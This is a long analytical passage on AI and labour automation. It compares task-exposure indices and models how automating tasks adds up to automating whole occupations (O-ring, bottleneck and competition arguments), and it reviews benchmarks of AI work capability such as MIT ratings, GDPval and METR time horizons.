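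Weighting tasks by the time they take helps estimate how much work AI could take over. It doesn't help determine whether AI has reached a milestone that requires every task, because a task that takes ten minutes a month still has to be done.

### Letting the hardest part limit the score

An average can hide a step that AI can't do. Two indices published in 2026 are designed to correct for this, but both apply the correction within each task and then average across tasks.

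Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, had seven open-weight models rate the exposure of nearly 19,000 occupation-task pairs. Each model had to split a task into two to five parts and rate the whole task by the part that takes up most of the time, so that a long physical examination would not look exposed just because it involves some quick drafting. The researchers combined the ratings using estimates of working time, and gave more weight to the models whose ratings best matched how people use Claude.

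The new scores are lower for most occupations. The score for court reporters fell from 0.96 on the 2023 scale to 0.21, but the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. With the new scores, 23.0% of US workers were in occupations above 0.5, compared with 27.7% with GPT-4's 2023 ratings.

This doesn't mean that AI became less capable. The newer ratings assume a system that can browse the web and work in office software, and most of the models put more tasks in E1 than GPT-4 had. They put far fewer in E2. Whether the new count is higher or lower than the old one therefore depends on how much credit E2 gets:

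| Credit for E2 tasks | Workers above 0.5, 2023 ratings | Workers above 0.5, 2026 index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 8.6 million |
| One quarter | 10.5 million | 16.8 million |
| One half | 36.2 million | 30.1 million |
| Three quarters | 61.5 million | 38.0 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 45.0 million |

Mouchel and colleagues call this credit "a choice that no data can settle". On the 2023 ratings, that choice changes the number of workers counted as exposed by a factor of more than 13.

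In *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, Gao and Huang (2026) use a stricter rule that scores a task only as high as its least automatable activity. If AI can do four of a task's five activities perfectly and can't do the fifth at all, an average gives 0.8, but their rule gives zero. They then average each occupation's task scores, weighted by importance. Only 41 of 923 occupations (4.4%) reach 0.60, their threshold for high exposure, and none scores above 0.71.

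The small number is partly a result of the scoring method. Gao and Huang also score the harm that a failure could cause, and they give zero to any activity where a mistake could injure or kill someone, however capable the AI is. The index is therefore partly a judgement about what firms would be willing to adopt, as well as what is feasible. The four models that did the scoring were also small and well behind the frontier by 2026.

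Some occupations' rankings have reversed since 2013. Frey and Osborne used fashion designers as an example of an occupation that creativity could protect from automation, but Gao and Huang rank them sixth out of 923 occupations for exposure.

Comparing these indices across years reveals little about progress in AI, because the scores depend heavily on the rater. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, describe a study by Yin and others that gave the 2023 instructions to three newer models. The models' average exposure scores differed by a factor of 3.6.

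### Does exposure predict job loss?

Counting tasks rather than occupations does not reliably change estimates of how many jobs are at risk. In 2025, Frank, Ahn and Moro compared a decade of exposure measures and found that the measures correlated weakly with one another, sometimes negatively, according to Lund and colleagues. No single measure predicted unemployment risk well.

Timing is another problem, because exposed occupations were already changing in unusual ways before language models were widely available. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues argue that these jobs were already getting worse. In *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026), the earlier change goes the other way, with highly exposed occupations gaining employment in 2020 and 2021 as professional work moved online.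 In either case, a simple before-and-after comparison could attribute to AI a trend that had another cause.

Exposure also differs from use. The same paper combines several exposure measures into a corrected score, which correlates at only 0.28 with the share of workers who say they use AI. Measures based on actual use have a different weakness, because an AI platform's users are not typical workers. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) finds that more exposed occupations have weaker official growth projections, but reweighting the data to match the workforce shrinks the relationship by almost half, from −0.70 to −0.38.

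Even a perfect count of automatable tasks wouldn't be enough to estimate how many jobs are at risk, because the effect on employment also depends on which tasks are automated. Krass's *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?* describes research by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson on two clerical occupations in which computers took over routine tasks. The work left for accounting clerks needed more expertise, so their wages rose and their numbers fell. The work left for inventory clerks needed less expertise, so their wages fell and their numbers rose.

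Defenders of exposure scores reply that better scores have some predictive power. Lund and colleagues report that a combination of five measures by Frank, Ahn and Moro explained 29.8% of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations. This is an improvement, but it leaves about 70% unexplained.

They also cite Dominski and Lee, who updated their exposure scores as AI improved and found that employment fell by 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points for every ten points of exposure. This is hard to believe as an effect of AI over about two years, because employment in two occupations 50 points apart in exposure would have diverged by at least 28 percentage points. By contrast, Arnon found that in 2024 employment in the jobs AI could do entirely was only 0.75% lower than in 2021.

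Eloundou and colleagues' scores were not forecasts of job loss. They wrote that they did not distinguish between helping workers and displacing them, and they did not predict when anyone would adopt the technology. This answers criticism of the original scores, but not of their use to predict which jobs will disappear.

### Why occupations look easier here and harder in the surveys

Studies of job risk count how many jobs machines could do by some date. The FAOL question is about when machines could do the last occupation. If *T*ᵢ is the year in which machines can do occupation *i*, then

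- the share at risk by year *t* is the share of workers in occupations with *T*ᵢ ≤ *t*
- the date of FAOL is the largest *T*ᵢ.

Most jobs could be at risk long before full automation of labor (FAOL). If machines could do nine out of ten equally large occupations by 2035 and the tenth only in 2116, then 90% of jobs would be at risk by 2035, but FAOL would not arrive until 2116.

The two literatures can give similar estimates for the same occupation. Frey and Osborne gave retail salespeople a 92% chance of being automatable in "perhaps a decade or two". The 2016 ESPAI forecasts for that occupation were 10 years from respondents who had studied in Asia and 20 from those who had studied in North America. The AI researchers Walsh surveyed likewise thought that about 31 of the 70 occupations were at risk within two decades, but they didn't expect machines to be able to do most occupations until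 2061.

This explains how counting occupations can produce both a high risk and a late date. Counting tasks has the opposite effects for a separate reason, probably because difficult work enters one estimate through tasks and the other through occupations. When Arntz and colleagues switched from occupations to tasks, they counted the meetings and conversations that an occupation's overall score had hidden, and the risk fell. In the ESPAI, the occupation questions bring difficult work to mind by asking respondents to name one of the last occupations to be automated.

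The two literatures also add up tasks differently. Suppose an economy has ten tasks, and that machines can do eight of them by 2035 and the other two in 2100. Divide the tasks among five equally large occupations, with two tasks in each:

| | Both hard tasks in one occupation | Hard tasks in two occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs with at least half their tasks automatable by 2035 | 80% | 100% |
| Jobs with all their tasks automatable by 2035 | 80% | 60% |
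| Year machines can do every task | 2100 | 2100 |
| Year machines can do every occupation | 2100 | 2100 |

Spreading the hard tasks across occupations raises the count of at-risk jobs under one threshold and lowers it under the other, but doesn't change the final year. Research on job risk can therefore show why counts vary so much with the unit and the threshold. It can't explain a 69-year gap between the last task and the last occupation, unless doing an occupation requires much more than doing all its tasks.

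## How does automating tasks add up to automating a job?

Machines can do a whole job only once they can do its hardest task, so a typical job becomes automatable long after a typical task. A small hypothetical model shows how long this delay can be and which differences between forecasts it can explain.

Take a job with 20 tasks. This is close to the O*NET average, which Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, put at 18.5 tasks per occupation. Suppose there is a 95% chance that machines can do any given task by some date, and that the chances are independent, so success at one task tells you nothing about the others. The chance that machines can do the first two tasks is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. For all 20 it is

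0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Someone who is 95% confident about each task should therefore be only 36% confident about the job. To be 95% confident about the job, they would need to be 99.7% confident about each task.

### Adding time

We can now assign each task a wait until machines can do it. We assume that these waits follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. The median wait is 10 years, and sigma, which controls the spread, is 1. About two thirds of tasks then become automatable between year 4 and year 27, and a few take centuries. The numbers are only illustrative, but the long tail matters here.

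The dates follow in four steps:

1. Half of all tasks are automatable by year 10, because that is the median.
2. On a bell curve, 90% of cases lie below a point 1.28 standard deviations above the middle. Since these are logarithms, each standard deviation multiplies the wait by *e*, or about 2.7. So 90% of tasks are automatable by year 10 × *e*^1.28, which is about year 36.
3. For 99% of tasks the point is 2.33 standard deviations up, which gives about year 102.
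4. A job needs all 20 of its tasks. If F(*t*) is the share of tasks automatable by year *t*, the chance that all 20 are is F(*t*)²⁰. This reaches 50% when F(*t*) is 96.6%, or 1.82 standard deviations up, at about year 62.

| Year | Tasks automatable | 20-task jobs fully automatable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | About one in a million |
| 20 | 76% | 0.4% |
| 36 | 90% | 12% |
| 62 | 96.6% | 50% |
| 102 | 99% | 82% |
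| 129 | 99.5% | 90% |

At year 36 the average job has only two tasks left, but half of all jobs still need at least another 26 years.

The number of tasks also matters. The typical job becomes automatable at year 31 if it has five tasks and at year 73 if it has 29. The same job could be described with either count. O*NET lists 29 tasks for truck drivers, but Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, treats long-haul trucking as a job with very few core tasks, because other people do the loading and logistics. Imas concludes that truckers are more at risk than management consultants, whose job combines at least seven or eight tasks.

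### When tasks are linked

Independence is the model's least realistic assumption. A machine that can draft a contract can probably summarise one too.

Links between the tasks could greatly change the result of the first calculation. If the same breakthrough would make all 20 tasks automatable at once, the chance for the whole job is 95%, the same as for each task. Links can also lower the chance. If machines will always fail at exactly one of the 20 tasks, and each task is equally likely to be that one, then each task has a 95% chance of being automatable but the whole job has no chance.

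For the version with dates, suppose the economy has 1,000 occupations of 20 tasks each, roughly the size of O*NET. This time, some occupations have only easy tasks and others only hard ones, while the spread of dates across all tasks stays the same. The table gives median years. "Half linked" means that half of the variation in (log) waits comes from the occupation and half from the individual task.

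| Version of the model | 90% of tasks | Typical job | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tasks, sigma 1 | 36 | 62 | About 530 | About 530 |
| Half linked within jobs, sigma 1 | 36 | 37 | About 520 | About 520 |
| Fully linked within jobs, sigma 1 | 36 | 10 | About 245 | About 245 |
| Independent tasks, sigma 0.7 | 25 | 36 | About 160 | About 160 |

Links bring forward the date when the typical job is automated a great deal, but they move the date for the last job much less, because some of the 1,000 occupations will consist entirely of hard tasks. The last row uses a narrower spread, chosen to match the waits of 10, 25 and 50 years that respondents to Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey gave for 50%, 90% and 99% of tasks.

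Progress could also speed up partway through, for instance if machines took over AI research. If everything after year 36 in the first row happened ten times as fast, the last task would become automatable around year 85 instead of year 530. By contrast, in the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), the share of tasks that people do shrinks as a power law, even when the economy ends up fully automated. A power law eventually falls more slowly than the lognormal tail here, so the last tasks would take even longer to automate.

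There is also direct evidence that tasks become automated in groups. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does only the drafting, a person has to check the draft. Having AI also fetch and analyse the data saves labor without adding another check. Giving AI a step can therefore be worthwhile even when a person would do that step better.

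A longer chain of steps is less likely to work from start to finish. With 95% reliability per step, a chain of 20 steps succeeds 36% of the time, so it takes 2.8 attempts on average to get one good result. Repeated attempts are fine for a report if they take little time and money and the checker catches every failure, but they would not be fine for surgery.

Demirer and colleagues tested the idea by combining ratings of what AI can do with records of how people use Claude. AI did neighbouring steps together far more often than would happen by chance, and it was more likely to do a given step in workflows where it also did the steps on either side. It did less of the work when the steps it was good at were scattered. O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so the team had a language model supply one, but they found the same clustering in business processes that practitioners had put in order.

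### The last task is the same task

In every row of the table, the dates for every task and every occupation are identical. Changing the assumptions can't separate them. If *T* is the year in which a task becomes automatable, then

date of the last occupation = largest *T* within any occupation = largest *T* of all = date of the last task.

The difficulty of automating the last tasks can therefore explain a long wait between "90% of tasks" and "all occupations". That wait is nearly 500 years in the first row and still about 135 years in the last. But this difficulty can't explain the gap in the ESPAI, which is between "every task" and "every occupation".

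To produce that gap, the model also needs an extra wait *W* between the year when machines can do all of a job's tasks and the year when they can do the job. For the 2023 medians, *W* would have to be about 69 years for at least one occupation. Economists have studied several reasons why the last part of a job might be hard to automate. The question is whether any of them could make *W* that long, or whether they only make the last task harder to automate.

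### One weak step

The best-known reason takes its name from the rubber seal, an O-ring, whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed that many products work the same way, so that one bad step spoils everything. Output is then a product instead of a sum:

output = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*₂₀,

where each *q* is the quality of one task. If 19 tasks go perfectly and one scores zero, the output is zero.

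*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, applies this to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism.

Automating some of a worker's tasks can greatly raise output by freeing time for the rest. For example, a worker might divide the day equally among 20 tasks, where the quality of each is proportional to the time spent on it and output is the product of all 20 qualities. If machines take over ten of the tasks, the worker can spend twice as much time on each of the other ten, which doubles their quality. Those ten doublings multiply output by 1,024 if the machines do their tasks as well as the worker did. Output rises as long as the machines are more than half as good as the worker was, because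 ten halvings would exactly cancel the ten doublings. The gain would be smaller in real work, since few people would do a task twice as well with twice the time. But it is plausible that the freed time would still raise output, which explains how wages can rise as machines take over more of a job.

Automating one task changes the value of automating the others, so firms may adopt no machines for a long time and then several at once. It also makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, so Gans and Goldfarb think that exposure scores, which simply add up tasks, overstate job losses.

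Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, discusses a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents could spend the time on strategy. Gans adds that the firm might instead need fewer lawyers. The outcome depends partly on whether clients buy much more legal work when it gets better and cheaper.

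O-ring production gives a good reason why jobs would outlast most of their tasks, but it doesn't supply the missing *W*. If machines beat people at every task, every *q* is higher with machines, and so is the product. But a person with only one task left can spend the whole day on it, and might then outperform a machine that beats an ordinary worker at that task. A respondent who took "human workers" to mean people doing their jobs as they do now could therefore expect HLMI somewhat before FAOL. Still, it is hard to explain a gap of decades this way unless machines improve very slowly after passing ordinary workers.

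### The telephone switchboard

A better candidate for *W* is the difficulty of fitting a machine into everything around it. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2023) studies an extreme case, the American telephone company AT&T. In the early twentieth century, more than half of its workforce were operators who connected calls by hand. An inventor came up with mechanical switching in 1889, but AT&T didn't install its first dial telephones until 1919, and it replaced its last local operators, on an island off California, in 1978.

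Automating one task, telephone switching, took almost 90 years. Feigenbaum and Gross call switching an "integral task", meaning one that interacts with many others. AT&T had built its prices, billing, equipment and customer service around operators, and it had to change all of these before the machines were useful. After that, cost was the obstacle. Mechanical switching mainly helped control the complexity of big exchanges, where the number of possible connections was enormous, so it did little for a small town.

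The ninety-year delay is longer than the 69-year ESPAI gap, but most of it wouldn't count towards that gap, because the survey asked about feasibility and machines could switch calls somewhere long before they did so everywhere. Cost is the strongest part of the parallel. Both HLMI and FAOL require machines to be cheaper than people, and for decades mechanical switching was not worth its cost in small exchanges. But this delayed the automation of a task, so it would hold back HLMI as well as FAOL.

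Li and colleagues find a similar obstacle in modern AI. Getting a system from good to nearly perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than making it good, so it is often cheapest to have a machine do most of a task and a person do the rest. They applied this to 420 visual tasks, such as inspecting products. If each firm had to build its own system, automation would be worth paying for on work that accounts for about 11% of the wages paid for those tasks. The share rises sharply when many firms use the same system, which is how most firms now buy AI. This is also a reason to expect both milestones late, since a task that machines can do only at great expense doesn't count for HLMI either.

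### Moving to the tasks that are left

Jobs aren't the only things with weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model the economy as a set of tasks that are all essential, so that output depends heavily on whichever is scarcest. One simple version of their formula is

output = 1 / (1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂ + … + 1/*Y*₂₀),

where each *Y* is the amount of one task that gets done. Suppose 20 workers each do one unit of a different task. Output is 1/20. If machines then do unlimited amounts of 19 of the tasks, 19 of the fractions vanish and output rises to 1. This is 20 times as much, but it can't rise any further until someone does more of the last task.

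If the 19 displaced workers move to that task and are as good at it as the person already there, 20 units get done and output rises to 20, or 400 times the original level. According to *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and growth from the research group Epoch AI, the bottleneck is weaker when workers move between tasks faster. How fast they would move in practice is uncertain, since some moves require years of training, such as from truck driver to surgeon.

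When workers move to the last tasks left to automate, those tasks slow the economy less, but they don't become easier for machines. If anything, there is less pressure to automate them, because more people are available to do them.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, tasks that haven't been automated can hold back growth for decades. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when the last of these weak links disappear. Jones and Tonetti describe the numbers as preliminary, and the results depend on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks were automated in which year. The timing is less informative than the overall pattern, in which most of the effect comes at the very end.

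Firms can also combine the remaining tasks into fewer jobs. In the first version of the model, at year 36, ten jobs with two remaining tasks each could merge into one job with 20 tasks. The number of occupations could then fall by almost 90%, even though machines could do only 12% of the original occupations entirely. In Gans (2026), *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, a senior job can survive in this way while a junior one disappears.

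### New tasks

The model so far has a fixed list of tasks, but the real list grows. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson report that about 60% of American workers in 2018 were in specialties that did not exist in 1940. If inventing new work takes less time than automating it, AI might never automate every occupation.

But new occupations consist of new tasks, so the goal of automating every task would recede just as fast. New occupations would create a gap between the forecasts only if people treated the two questions differently, for example by counting only today's tasks but including whatever occupations people have in 2100. This could explain the ESPAI result, but there is no direct evidence for it. The question just before FAOL asked people to name an existing occupation, which if anything would have led them to think of today's occupations.

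Machines may also do the new work that automation creates. A machine good enough to do all current tasks would presumably learn many new ones faster than people could. Autor and Thompson expect new human expertise to emerge, but warn that it may emerge too slowly and that it usually benefits different people from those whose skills have lost value.

### Whether the expert or the routine part goes first

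Two jobs can lose the same number of tasks and change in opposite ways. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the direction depends on whether automation removes the part of the job that needed training. They compared the tasks listed for 303 American occupations in the late 1970s and in 2018, and counted a task as needing more expertise if its description used rare words specific to one field, such as plumbing or ornithology.

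Their two main examples are the accounting and inventory clerks mentioned earlier. Computers took over bookkeeping from accounting clerks but left them the problem-solving. Computers also took over pricing and record-keeping from inventory clerks but left them the counting and stocking.

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, number | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
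| Accounting clerks, real hourly wage | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks, number | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks, real hourly wage | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

The pattern holds across the 303 occupations. Where the remaining work became more expert, wages rose and employment fell relative to other occupations. Autor and Thompson's explanation is that fewer people qualify for harder work. They acknowledge that employment may instead have fallen because more productive workers met all the demand for what they produce.

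After 38 years of computers, both occupations still existed, and one had nearly tripled in size. This fits the model, in which automating many of an occupation's tasks is quite different from automating the last one. The model can't be used to estimate how long automating the last task will take, because Autor and Thompson assume that people in the occupation still have to do any tasks that haven't been automated.

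Their results do suggest that the incentive to automate the rest of a job depends on how its wage has changed. An accounting clerk's remaining work became more expensive, so a machine that could do it would save more money. But an inventory clerk's remaining work became cheaper, which means a machine would have to undercut a lower wage. The last jobs to be automated may therefore include some poorly paid ones that employers have little incentive to automate, as well as very difficult ones.

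### The argument from competition

The opposing view is that competition will soon force firms to automate the last human step. Suppose a company has automated everything except its chief executive. Every decision has to wait for one slow person, so a rival that automates that job too will overtake the company. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) applies the same reasoning to firms, governments and culture, and describes pressure on decision-makers at every level to reduce human involvement.

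When a human task is the bottleneck in a process, the person doing it becomes more valuable, but so does automating the task. Suppose a process takes 100 hours, including five for a manager's approval. Automating the approval first would save at most 5% of the time. Once machines have cut the other 95 hours to one, the process takes six hours, and automating the approval would make it about six times as fast.

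The wage bill adds to the incentive to automate the last task. Imas gives the example of a firm that could spend $10 million to automate one task. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the firm still has to employ someone to do them, but if it is the only task left, the firm saves the entire salary. A reader's comment under the article concludes that people in such jobs will become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value.

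Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, turn the competitive pressure into a formal model. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all of the saving, but the worker's lost spending hurts every firm in the industry. With *N* equal firms, each one automates the share

(*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) / *k*

of its tasks, up to a maximum of 100%. Here *s* is the saving per task, *ℓ* is the industry's lost sales per task, and *k* measures how quickly it gets harder to fit in each further task.

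In their illustrative figures, with the wage set at 1, *s* is 0.7 and *ℓ* is 0.35. If integrating the last task would cost a full wage (*k* = 1), a monopolist would automate 35% of its tasks and two competing firms would each automate about 53%. A large number of firms would each approach 70%, double the monopolist's share, leaving about 30% of the work to humans. If *k* were 0.7 or less, a large number of competing firms would automate everything.

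So even in a model built to show that competition causes too much automation, competition alone doesn't lead firms to automate a whole job. That depends on the cost of automating the last task. New firms might avoid some of this cost by never employing anyone. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models how firms combine people and machines, and finds that an industry divided into all-human and all-machine firms can change abruptly, with the all-human firms disappearing once AI production becomes cheaper. AT&T spent decades adapting a business designed around operators, while a company founded with automatic switches would have had no such business to adapt.

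### Comparing the two views with the record

On the bottleneck view, people keep the part of a job that isn't automated and often do well from it. Proponents often cite radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned that machines would displace radiologists, but talk notes published by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance describe the specialty as among the highest paid and hiring in record numbers. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) distinguishes jobs like this, whose tasks are difficult to separate, from jobs that firms can easily split up. When the tasks are difficult to separate, AI improves the work without replacing the worker.

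The competition view predicts that people will quickly disappear from a job once machines are better at the last part of it too. Chess is the clearest example because it has no customers to reassure and no equipment to rebuild, so almost all the other obstacles to automation are missing. Autor and Thompson recall that teams of a human and a computer briefly beat both humans and computers playing alone. Then the computers improved, and the human partner had nothing to add.

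These cases are consistent because radiologists still have tasks that machines can't do well enough, while the human partner on a chess team no longer does. AT&T is harder for the competition view to explain, since it kept using operators for decades after the machines existed. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that the company's monopoly fully explains the delay, because regulation rewarded AT&T for investing in equipment and its size made new technology easier to adopt.

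The evidence favours the bottleneck view until machines can do the last task at a reasonable cost, and the competition view after that. Neither view supports a 69-year wait between the last task and the last occupation. Bottlenecks delay both milestones together. Competition mostly affects adoption, which respondents were told to ignore, but it also gives firms a reason to pay for the research that makes a whole job automatable. If *W* were 69 years, firms would have left the enormous reward for automating whole jobs unclaimed for two generations, even with machines available to do the research.

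## How well can AI do work tasks, and how have forecasts about tasks fared?

AI can already do a large share of the short, clearly described tasks that people do at a computer, and it reached several milestones in mathematics decades earlier than researchers had predicted. It does much worse at physical work and at work where nobody has spelled out the goal. Most of the evidence comes from three projects. All three can test AI only on tasks that someone has written down, so they provide limited evidence about "every task".

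### Ratings from people who do the work

The broadest test comes from MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected over 60,000 ratings of AI's work on 6,648 O*NET tasks. They did this in four steps:

1. GPT-4 screened 18,786 O*NET tasks and kept the 11,768 (63%) where it estimated that a language model would save at least 10% of a worker's time.
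2. GPT-5 turned these into specific assignments of about 150 words, each containing all the information needed to do it.
3. Five models, out of a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each assignment in no more than 700 words.
4. Someone with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the five answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them.

A 7 means a manager would accept the answer without edits, an 8 means it matches an average worker's answer, and a 9 means it is better than an average worker's. Across all the models, 60% of answers got at least a 7, 50% got at least an 8, and 27% got a 9.

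On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the share of the best models' answers rated 7 or higher rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If that trend continues, the share will be between 88% and 97% for most of the tasks by 2030, depending on how long the task takes.

HLMI requires machines to be better than human workers, so the closest match on this scale is a 9. The projection for a 9 is 78% to 91% of answers by 2030. AI would still fail to beat an average worker on roughly 10% to 20% of answers, even though the tasks were chosen because language models can help with them.

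Mertens and colleagues seem too confident in calling these projections an upper bound. They reason that growth in computing power may slow, but progress could also speed up. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a November 2026 study found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. The newest model in the MIT data is also more than a year old.

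The study leaves out most physical work, which skews comparisons between job families. Of the 22 families, installation, maintenance and repair had the highest success rate, at 69%, and legal work had the lowest, at 50%. But the raters saw only the parts of a repairer's job that someone can do in writing, so these rates don't mean that AI is better at repairing boilers than at law.

The assignments also leave out the work of finding context. A real worker has to find the right file, ask a colleague what the client meant and notice that last year's figures were wrong. GPT-5 had already put everything relevant into each assignment, so the models never had to look for it.

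### Finished work compared with a professional's

OpenAI's GDPval tests AI against experienced professionals instead of asking for a rating. Its tasks come from people with an average of 14 years in their field (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026, *GDPval*). Epoch AI describes the set as 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations. The occupations are the highest-earning, mostly digital ones in nine large sectors of the US economy, such as finance, healthcare and government.

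Each task produces something an employer could use, such as a spreadsheet or a presentation. An expert reads the task and ranks two unlabelled results, one by a model and one by a professional. By spring 2026 the best model won or tied in about 74% of these comparisons.

The most recent scores no longer measure the distance from human professionals. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* ranks models against one another with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Under the usual Elo formula, a model that leads by *d* points should win a share

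1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of its comparisons. A lead of nine points gives 51.3%, so the top three are practically level. Nothing in those numbers shows how often any of them would beat a person.

GDPval excludes jobs that are mostly physical. Each task gives a model a clear request for one piece of work, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the model can identify when a client needs a different spreadsheet from the one requested.

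This may be part of why AI does less well when employers try it on their own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports on six recent models given tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, not even the two that top its index of AI capabilities. One research group's work is a small sample, but the tasks were not designed to be easy to mark.

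### Tasks measured by how long people take

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the "50% time horizon", the amount of time human experts need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

To estimate it, METR pays experts to do the tasks and records their times. It then runs the model on each task several times and fits a logistic curve, which one can write as

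P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*T*/*H*)^*k*).

Here *T* is the time a human takes to do the task, *H* is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and *k* controls how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *k* is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as *H*.

A model can always complete some tasks near the length of its 50% horizon and always fail others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third and always failed about a third.

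Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 reached around 110 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12 hours.

The 95% confidence interval for the second figure is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the tests have few tasks long enough to be hard for the newest models. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

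METR published an updated set of tests on November 20, 2026, that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, as Newsroom America reports, but models are weaker on tasks that need judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

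The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the times humans take on the tasks changed the doubling time by no more than 10%. But a plausible systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for noise in task lengths might reduce the best models' 50% horizons by around 30%, but couldn't rule out no reduction or one as large as 60%.

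Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from two minutes to 30. Raising an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The bigger problem for a forecast of "every task" is that METR's published horizons cover only software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

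The human times also come from people new to the project, as a freelancer would be. Someone who already knows the code might need far less time, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of an experienced employee's work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the commentator Ramez Naam compares horizons extrapolated from METR's trend with data on AI's work inside two developers. At 80% success, the extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam is criticizing the extrapolation, not METR's own measurements. Differences in method would have to be enormous to account for these ratios.

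### Why the two success curves look so different

In the MIT data, AI's success hardly depends on how long a task takes. If AI succeeds at 60% of tasks of a given length, its success rate on tasks ten times as long is less than seven percentage points lower. Mertens and colleagues estimated the same relationship from METR's data and found a slope four times as steep, which would lower the success rate from 60% to about 34% for the same increase in length.

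On METR's curve, models go fairly quickly from nearly always failing at tasks of a given length to nearly always succeeding. Mertens and colleagues call this a "crashing wave" and describe their own results as a "rising tide", in which AI gradually gets better at long and short tasks together.

The slope also determines what a doubling time means. The MIT data imply that the feasible task length doubles every 2.7 months, compared with every seven months in METR's data. But the MIT curve is so flat that a task twice as long is hardly any harder, so a small improvement is enough to double the feasible length. The 2.7-month doubling time corresponds to a rise in success rates of eight to ten percentage points a year. On METR's steeper curve, an equal yearly gain in the odds of success would double the feasible length only about every 11 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report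 the change in success rates.

They rule out some explanations for the difference. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks barely changes its slope, and workers would have to misjudge task lengths by a typical factor of 5.5 for their errors to explain the difference. They think the type of task matters more, since METR's tasks are mostly technical problems with definite answers.

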